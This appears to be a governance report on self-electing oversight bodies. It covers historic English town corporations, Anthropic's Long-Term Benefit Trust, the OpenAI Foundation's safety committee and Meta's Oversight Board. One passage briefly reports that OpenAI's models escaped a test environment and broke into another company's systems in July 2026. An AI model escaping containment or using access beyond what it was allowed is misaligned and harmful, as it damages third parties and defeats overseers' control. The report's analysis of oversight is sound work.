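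### How England's self-electing towns lost their power

The ICRC and the IOC have been able to reform themselves, but Parliament had to replace most of England's self-electing town corporations. Many of these became closed only over time. Some charters let the townspeople choose officers, but in the *Case of Corporations* (1598) the judges, who thought popular elections caused disorder, ruled that a small group could choose them if this was the established custom. The courts, which might have enforced the charters, instead helped make the corporations self-perpetuating.

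Parliament was also a poor enforcer while the corporations controlled the election of many of its members. The Reform Act of 1832 weakened that control by giving the parliamentary vote in the boroughs to men who occupied property worth £10 a year. The next year, the government set up its inquiry into the corporations. The commissioners gathered evidence of secrecy, exclusion and misuse of property. The Whigs used this evidence to argue for reform, which they were able to pass with the majority they had won from the new voters.

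The Municipal Corporations Act of 1835 replaced 178 corporations with elected councils. Men who had occupied property in the town and paid local taxes for about three years could vote. Councillors served three years, and a third of the seats came up for election each year, so voters could punish a bad council quickly without replacing everyone at once. The Act also required councils to have their accounts audited and to use the towns' income for the inhabitants' benefit. It left out the City of London, whose common council already faced yearly elections.

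Leicester's government changed greatly when an elected council replaced its self-elected Tory corporation, which had spent about £10,000 on the parliamentary election of 1826. The Liberals won nearly all the seats in the first council election, and the new council sold the old corporation's ceremonial mace and silver. But the new rulers also came from a small circle. So many of the early mayors belonged to one Unitarian chapel that people called the chapel the "Mayors' Nest".

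Elections also gave councils new reasons to neglect some of the people they served. The voters paid the local taxes, and many didn't want to pay for sewers and clean water in poorer districts. Some towns took decades to spend much on either. The new councils had to satisfy more people than the old corporations, which had often ignored most inhabitants, but women and many of the poor still had no vote.

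The House of Lords preserved part of the old system by insisting that a quarter of each council be aldermen, whom the councillors chose for six-year terms. A party with a majority could fill these seats with its own supporters and sometimes keep control of the council after losing the next election. Parliament didn't abolish the arrangement in most of England until 1974.

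## Can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold to its purpose?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has the legal power to choose most of the company's directors, but its record is too short to show whether it will keep Anthropic to its mission. The trust is not publicly known to have stopped the company from doing anything it wanted to do. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders and employees have apparently been able to overrule the trust if they agree.

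### How the trust works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. But shareholders still elect the directors of such a company, and only shareholders can sue them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said it wanted most directors to answer also to someone with no financial interest.

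The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, which means it serves an aim, whereas most trusts hold property for named people. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's. It has seats for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in Anthropic. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the trust owns a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors.

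Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views, according to the 2023 article *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the three lawyers who wrote it, helped design the trust for Anthropic. They present the short terms as a way for trustees to re-evaluate one another often. Short terms also make it easy to drop a dissenter, as at the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

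The trust's main power is choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the company's stock market filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can give advice and ask for information, but Anthropic can withhold information in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy also promised the trustees quarterly reports on how the company was carrying out the policy.

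The trustees must receive advance notice of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust could block important decisions. Anthropic and its lawyers had mentioned only a right to notice. If that is all the trustees have, they could stop such a step only if their directors voted it down.

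It isn't clear that the directors would get to vote on whether to release a dangerous model, the decision that matters most. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on this.

A trust with no beneficiaries also needs someone who can take the trustees to court. The trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Morley and colleagues don't mention anyone who could sue on behalf of the public. Stockholders who cared about the mission could sue trustees for letting the company take risks, but Anthropic and its investors are much more likely to sue trustees who cost the company money.

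### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out five classes of shares.

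| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
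| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

The Class F share lets the founders decide nearly everything that shareholders vote on, including who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't control. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), issuing more stock can't dilute this power, and a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how to vote the Class F share. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. Anthropic justified the arrangement by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in a filing quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

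The trust's power has also unexpectedly helped management take part in nominating directors. Because the trust controls most board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister. Coles and colleagues' findings on American boards suggest that who takes part in nominations matters even when the directors are formally independent.

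The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at Anthropic. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover because a buyer can replace only about a third of the directors each year. They probably matter less to the trust, which can remove its own directors.

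The Class T share has no end date, so the trust should become more important when the founders leave, which makes drift more dangerous. While the founders remain, they can resist a trust that has drifted from its mission, but later trustees will answer to nobody with the same authority. Charitable foundations also seem to face a greater risk of drift once the last people who knew the founder are gone.

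### Who can overrule the trustees?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, raised the most serious doubt about the trust in 2024. He pointed out in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic hadn't published what vote this would take. He argued that even if stockholders never used this power, the threat of it could keep the trustees from doing anything stockholders would dislike. He also thought publishing the trust agreement would do Anthropic little harm unless its terms were weak.

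Some of the missing numbers were in the company's certificate of incorporation, a public document. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), changing the trust's powers took 75% of the relevant votes before November 2025 and 85% afterwards. Another route depended on the founders' shares. Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they didn't count towards either threshold. At 85%, anyone with a little over 15% of the votes could have blocked the main route. These rules protected the trust from most investors, but not necessarily from the founders.

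The certificate had changed by September 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found nothing in the new version that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public at the time. The voting agreement, a second contract that could limit whom the trustees may appoint, wasn't public either.

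Morley and colleagues defend the stockholders' power to override the trustees. Nobody had tried such a trust before, so its designers expected to get some things wrong. Normally, the trustees would fix a mistake by agreeing on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust could elect most of the board, with the directors. If the trustees themselves were the problem, a large enough majority of stockholders could act without them. The required majority rose over time because the company would learn more and the technology would become more powerful. Their argument is reasonable and answers the worry about lock-in, but they don't explain why the emergency power should belong to people who would lose money if the trustees were strict.

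Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think the investors' power makes the arrangement workable. Gioino (2026) reports in *Harvard Law* that their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors refused to renew the licence of the company selling the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the Israeli company permanent rights. Fried concludes that guardians may go too far and damage their own cause if they are hard to remove, but will know when to back off if they can lose their posts.

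Fried and Stein-Perlman expect the same behaviour from the trustees but disagree about whether it is good. Someone who thinks the main danger is a reckless board will want cautious trustees. But Anthropic created the trust for extreme situations in which caution towards investors could be the wrong choice. In 2023 it gave the example of ensuring that leaders evaluate new models for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market.

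The public offering seems to have moved the power to override the trust from investors to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, concluded from a close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If so, outside investors are no longer the main threat to the trust, and Fried's argument is somewhat weaker, because the people restraining the trustees would be the managers and staff whom the trustees are supposed to oversee.

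Requiring the employees' agreement is still a real safeguard, because many of them joined for the mission and some would probably object to dismantling the trust in order to release something dangerous. But they also own stock and may be loyal to their leaders. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after its board fired the chief executive.

Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discussed the offering with Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights. They asked what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Keeping the trustees free of any financial stake helps, but the founders, who could help overrule them, each own about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which should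 reduce the temptation to put profit first, but not remove it.

### Who have the trustees been?

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Only one of them, Neil Buddy Shah, is still there.

| Trustee | Background when appointed | Served | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, formerly at the charity evaluator GiveWell | Since 2023 | Still a trustee |
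| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 to December 2023 | Stayed at RAND |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher, founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 | Stayed at Evidence Action |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a group of effective altruism projects | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
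| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Since June 2025 | Still a trustee |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, former California Supreme Court judge | January to August 2026 | Chief global affairs officer at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 | Still a trustee |
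| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist and government science adviser | Since October 2026 | Still a trustee |

One of the trust's five seats was empty in late October 2026, and the five seem never to have all been filled at once since Matheny left in December 2023. These vacancies leave the choice of successors to very few people. Only three trustees were in office when Bernanke joined, and again when Stubbs did, so two people could have decided either appointment under majority rule.

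The trust's turnover has also been fast. In the random-copying example, a board of five took about 13 years to make the seven replacements that halved its diversity. The trust made four appointments in its first three years, and at that pace it would reach seven in about five years.

### Is the change in backgrounds drift?

The trust no longer has a specialist in AI safety, although Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

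The founding group didn't consist mainly of safety researchers either, so the change is smaller than it first appears. Only Christiano worked on technical safety full-time. Matheny had a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks, while Bahl and Shah came from global health. Christiano and Matheny both left within about eight months, before the trustees had chosen anyone. Christiano left to work for the government, and Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Co-optation therefore didn't remove the safety expertise, but the trustees haven't replaced it in the four appointments they have made since.

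Four appointments are very little evidence. If each new trustee were equally likely to come from any of the four fields on Anthropic's list, there would be a 32% chance that none came from AI safety. A trustee's background is also an imperfect guide to what they believe. Bernanke, for example, endorsed a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

New circumstances explain at least some of the choices. When Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment, Shah said that AI was becoming a defining factor in competition between countries and that the trust needed people who understood this. Someone who once ran the Federal Reserve could help a company whose products may disrupt the economy. Stubbs has led large scientific projects and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence. These are sensible additions, but the trust still needs technical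 knowledge of AI. The Co-operative Group's directors showed that sincere people may be unable to question managers in a field they don't know.

The founding purpose is little help in judging this, because it is nearly as broad as the Ford Foundation's and has already changed once. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must ensure that the company balances this purpose responsibly with the interests of its stockholders and the people it affects. That task is so broad that even a trust made up entirely of economists and diplomats could claim to be doing it.

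It is therefore too early to call the change drift. The stronger criticism is that since April 2024 the trust has lacked a kind of expertise that Anthropic itself says it should have. The trustees can easily correct this by filling the empty seat with someone who has worked on AI safety. If they fill it and several later vacancies without choosing such a person, chance and temporary needs will be much less convincing explanations for the gap.

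### A trustee becomes an executive

Cuéllar's move raises a different problem, because he went to work for the leaders he had been overseeing. He joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

Nothing suggests that he joined the trust to get the job. When he became a trustee, he had already announced plans to return to Stanford University that summer to run two programmes. He was also clearly qualified, having served in three presidential administrations and co-led California's working group on advanced AI models. Anthropic could reasonably want an executive who had spent months thinking about its public duties.

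The effect on the other trustees matters more than his motives. They can't own a stake in Anthropic, but they now know that a senior job there is possible, and a trustee who hopes for one has a reason to avoid annoying the people who could offer it. The prospect of government jobs after retirement seems to have swayed judges on India's Supreme Court, even though they also choose their own colleagues. But those judges had seen many of their predecessors get such jobs. One trustee's move isn't enough to make the others expect a job at Anthropic, though a second or third might be.

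It would also help to know when Cuéllar and the company first discussed the job. He was one of only three trustees when Bernanke joined in July, and he left a month later. If the talks had already started, someone about to become an executive was helping to choose the executives' overseers. This concern doesn't apply if the talks started after Bernanke joined.

### What has the trust done so far?

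Almost all of the trust's visible work is appointing directors. It chose Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. It probably also chose Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, who joined in February 2026. None of them is an AI safety specialist. Kreps joined as Luke Muehlhauser left the board. Muehlhauser worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and was known for his concern about AI risk.

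These choices support Mowshowitz's description of the trust more strongly than the trustees' own backgrounds do, since directors, not trustees, can dismiss a chief executive. Narasimhan and Liddell now make up the board's safety and risk committee. People who have run large organisations may be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive, but they will depend on others to tell them when a model is dangerous. The board will probably get most of that advice from Anthropic's own staff.

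The trust was slow to use its main power. Its right to elect most of the board took full effect in November 2024, but Anthropic didn't announce that trust-appointed directors were in the majority until April 2026. Kreps resigned the following month, and his seat was still empty in early October. For more than four months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally gets the deciding vote when the board ties, according to loops, so he could break a tie between the two groups even though the trust had the right to elect a majority.

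Even this count involves some guesswork. Anthropic didn't announce who had appointed Liddell, and loops inferred it by elimination. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's directors. If he is right, the trust's majority included the company's president. Because the trust exists to reassure outsiders, it should disclose which directors it chose.

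The lack of public conflict may mean that Anthropic's leaders agree with the trustees about most things, or that they drop plans they expect the trustees to oppose. It may also mean that the trustees are reluctant to challenge the company or lack the information to do so. The same explanations could apply to the unused votes of the Reuters guardians. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement remained untested and suggested that others might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

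## How have the OpenAI Foundation and Meta's Oversight Board fared?

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its strongest power in 2023 when it dismissed the chief executive, and most of its members were gone within five days. After a restructuring in 2025, its safety committee twice formally asked the company to delay a model, but outsiders can't tell how closely the committee supervises the company. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about social media posts, not AI safety, has often overruled Meta on individual posts but can't make Meta change its policies.

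### Who chooses OpenAI's directors?

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its directors have chosen one another. The bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed with California, made the directors its only members and let only members elect and remove directors. The board was therefore self-perpetuating, like those of the Ontario charities that CLEO describes. Directors stood for election every year, and their colleagues could remove any of them at any time without giving a reason.

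Those bylaws capped the board at seven members, and it now has eleven, so at least that rule has changed. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains how the nonprofit appoints the company's directors but not who appoints the nonprofit's own directors. None of OpenAI's written commitments to California gives an outsider a board seat or a veto over appointments, so the board very probably still fills its own vacancies.

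OpenAI's founding purpose was broad. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation committed the nonprofit to funding AI research and technology that would benefit the public, and to open-sourcing it "when applicable", a phrase loose enough to let OpenAI keep its best models closed. The mission is now to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company eventually removed the word "safely" from the statement. This looks like drift, although OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, still includes a commitment to long-term safety.

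### Five days in November 2023

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with the nonprofit's board in charge of it. *Non-profit motives* lists the six directors in office before the crisis. Sam Altman (the chief executive), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside. Any four of the six could add or remove a director. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board.

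On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" but gave no examples. Investors pressed them all weekend to reverse the decision. On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. By late Tuesday the directors had agreed to bring Altman back. D'Angelo was the only one of the six directors to stay on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

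OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court was needed to reverse its decision. The directors lost because most of the company's value was in its staff, who could leave and start again at Microsoft, which had money and computers ready for them. The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion and might have collapsed without him.

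The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of its company's board in 2025. Novo Nordisk's employees couldn't take its factories and patents with them, and the foundation had its own wealth and a former chief executive ready to take over. OpenAI's directors were part-timers with no staff, no money to keep the company running if investors pulled out, and no replacement for Altman whom the employees would follow. They weakened their position further by explaining almost nothing to the people who had to choose between them and Altman.

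The directors still had some bargaining power because only they could elect their replacements. Before leaving, they kept Altman off the new board and obtained an outside investigation. According to OpenAI's summary, the law firm WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because they were worried about product safety, and that his conduct didn't require his removal. He rejoined the board in March 2024. The new board had overseen the review, and OpenAI never published the full findings. If the summary is right, the old board wasn't trying to stop a dangerous product when it dismissed Altman in 2023. A board that did try would probably meet at least as much resistance from investors, though perhaps less from staff.

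### What OpenAI promised in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have sued to stop this. After nearly a year of talks they accepted a compromise, which took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the shares in the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

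The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. It does this through a special class of stock, much as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring.

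The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitments to California, and Delaware obtained nearly the same ones. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't be a company director. OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about the agreement.

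These terms are much better than OpenAI's first proposal, and the improvement suggests that an enforcer with a credible threat can protect a founding purpose. But they are weaker than the earlier arrangement, in which the nonprofit controlled the whole business and the mission came ahead of profit in every decision. Now the mission has that priority only on safety and security, and OpenAI hasn't published its definition of those words or the 2024 document that sets out the committee's powers.

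The nonprofit also lost its right to all profits above a cap. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have given the nonprofit more than half of the company's shares. OpenAI points out that the Foundation will receive significant additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain objects that this rewards speed, but the Foundation's existing shares also reward it. Those shares were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so the Foundation would lose money if its committee had to stop a profitable release, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no such stake.

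Dismissing the chief executive has also become harder. It now takes two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, according to an analysis by an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI (Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026)). All three non-employee directors voted against Altman in 2023, so the new threshold wouldn't have saved him then. But the company now has eight, so three of them can block his dismissal. The Foundation could presumably replace them first, but that would be slower and more public.

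### The committee's record

The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee matters comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. This is more than anyone has publicly reported about Anthropic's trust, but Kolter was describing his own committee, and the reasons for the delays and their length are not public.

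Not For Private Gain (2026) went through the commitments one by one in September 2026. It judged that OpenAI was clearly meeting five of the twenty it listed and might be breaking three. It presumed compliance with eight others, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. The most important commitments for oversight are these:

| Commitment | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The committee can halt a release | Two formal requests for delay |
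| The company's directors put the mission first on safety | The rule is in the company's charter, but critics doubt that the directors follow it |
| The company provides the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs | No sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Only Altman is an employee, but several others have business ties to OpenAI |
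| A second director, besides the committee's chair, serves only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No report found |

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says it arranged this to avoid "fragmented governance", and Inside Philanthropy reports that Taylor, who chairs both boards, has argued that the structure keeps the mission at the centre. Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish study gives this some support, since a little overlap went with better returns, but one or two shared directors worked best there, far fewer than OpenAI's nine. The Foundation's directors can replace the company's board if it puts profit ahead of the mission, but almost all of them sit on that board.

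The company's board decides which of its own directors are independent. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. D'Angelo has a personal stake in the chip maker Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, according to the critical website *OpenAI Report Card*. He is also the only one of the eight outside directors who joined before Altman became chief executive in 2019. The other seven count as co-opted under Coles and colleagues' measure, which raises doubts about whether they would stop a release that Altman wanted.

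Staffing may be a bigger weakness than overlap. Committee members have other jobs, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but still had no chief executive. When a lawyer asked Taylor in court whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

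A committee can oversee research without doing any, so Taylor's answer doesn't prove neglect. The Foundation can also borrow the company's employees for free, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree about how much help it needs. But those employees would be checking the work of the company they report to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The incident is a serious test of whether the committee learns of problems in time. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation, but nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

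The committee also depends on employees being willing to bring it bad news. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired told the committee that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They acknowledged that accounts of what had happened differed. Even so, a committee without staff would be hurt more than most if employees stopped talking. OpenAI began embedding outside assessors within the company in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They might give the committee another source of information.

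### Does Christiano's appointment keep the promise?

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He also advises the US government on AI, and in that role will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

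The memorandum required that within a year "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment probably satisfies this. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, and OpenAI's description of a director who would "transition" off the company's board fits that reading. No existing director has made that move. But the point was to have a second person whose only duty was to the nonprofit, and Christiano provides that at least as well as someone who had already served on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to OpenAI, also counts the promise as kept, though only just.

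In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Choosing someone with these views makes a self-perpetuating board less insular. The appointment came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the July incident, and its timing recalls the Rockefeller trustees' election of William Howard Taft, who soon resigned. Christiano's effect will depend on whether he stays and whether the other committee members vote with him.

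### The missing report and the lawsuit

As of early December 2026, there was no sign of OpenAI's first public report on its progress towards the mission. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" without naming a date, but more than thirteen months had passed since the restructuring. Even a delay of a few weeks matters because the report was supposed to give the public a regular account of a committee that otherwise works in private.

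California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026 over the July incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to businesses generally, so it doesn't directly test whether the Foundation's directors neglected their charitable duties. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders haven't given the state the information it needs.

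The suit names the Foundation, which was meant to supervise OpenAI on the public's behalf, as a defendant alongside the company. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general's office. The court hasn't yet decided the case.

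### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, created its Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Under the board's 2019 charter, the company chose the first co-chairs, and together they picked the other original members. After that, a committee of members was to select new members, and the trustees of a separate trust would formally appoint them. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how the member decided a case.

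Meta appointed the first trustees of the Oversight Board's irrevocable trust and put in $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take this money back if it dislikes a ruling, so the board has more financial protection than OpenAI's directors had in 2023. But the trust will need more money as it spends its capital, and the board has no other large source of income. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that the board was planning layoffs. The board therefore has a reason to stay on reasonable terms with Meta, even if nobody threatens it.

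Meta must carry out the board's decision on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to consider and answer the board's policy recommendations. In a 2023 case about Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, the board ruled that a video in which he threatened his opponents had to come down, and Meta removed it. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, and Meta refused.

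The Oversight Board's remit has grown. At first, users could appeal only when Facebook or Instagram took their posts down. From 2021 they could also challenge posts the company had left up, and in 2024 the board began to cover Threads, another Meta social network. Charter changes need the agreement of Meta, most of the trustees and most of the board, so Meta can't formally shrink the remit alone, but it can block any expansion.

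Meta can also change the rules that the board applies. In January 2025 the company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board had no power under its charter to stop the changes, but it complained in April that Meta had announced them "hastily", without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights.

By the Oversight Board's own count in late 2025, Meta had carried out about three-quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations. That is a respectable record for advice, but Meta could accept the easy recommendations and refuse the difficult ones, and the count doesn't distinguish between them.

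Meta's Oversight Board has overturned Meta's decisions more often than it has upheld them, so it doesn't look captured on individual cases. It also has full-time staff and publishes its reasoning, which makes its work much easier to judge than the work of OpenAI's safety committee. But reversing a decision on a post costs Meta very little, while halting a major AI model's release could cost OpenAI billions of dollars, so Meta's compliance on posts is weak evidence that an AI company would obey its overseers on a release.

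## Which rules slow drift and capture?

Many rules slow capture by bringing in new people, which is also how a body drifts. A founder therefore has to decide which failure would be worse. This conflict is smaller for a few measures, such as giving overseers their own staff and barring them from jobs at the company they oversee.

### Term and age limits

Term limits mainly work against capture, because they end long friendships between members and the managers they oversee. Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary found in *Zombie Board* (2018) that American companies did best when their directors had served about a decade on average. Successful companies might keep their directors longer, so Huang and Hilary also looked at directors who died suddenly. Share prices tended to rise if the death moved the board's average tenure closer to the best level, and to fall if it moved the average further away.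 This suggests that directors learn for some years and then get too comfortable, though the study measured value to shareholders, not loyalty to a purpose.

The drawback of shorter terms is that the board chooses new members more often, which speeds drift. In the random-copying example, a nine-member board's diversity halves in about 25 years if everyone serves nine years, and in about 16 if everyone serves six.

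New members also know less than the managers. John Carey and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 US states in 2002 and found that term limits had shifted power from legislatures to governors and officials. The limits had almost no effect on what kinds of people won seats, so turnover alone may not make an oversight body less insular.

Age limits are cruder. They prevent an organisation from being run by people in their nineties, as the Latter-day Saint church has been, but someone who joins at 40 can still stay for 30 years.

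### Approval from outside

The IFRS Foundation oversees the accounting standards that listed companies use in most countries outside the United States. Its trustees chose their own successors from 2001, and European politicians in particular objected that a private body was writing what amounted to law. In 2009 the foundation added a Monitoring Board of public authorities, including the European Commission, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Japan's financial regulator. This board must approve each new trustee but has no say over the content of the standards.

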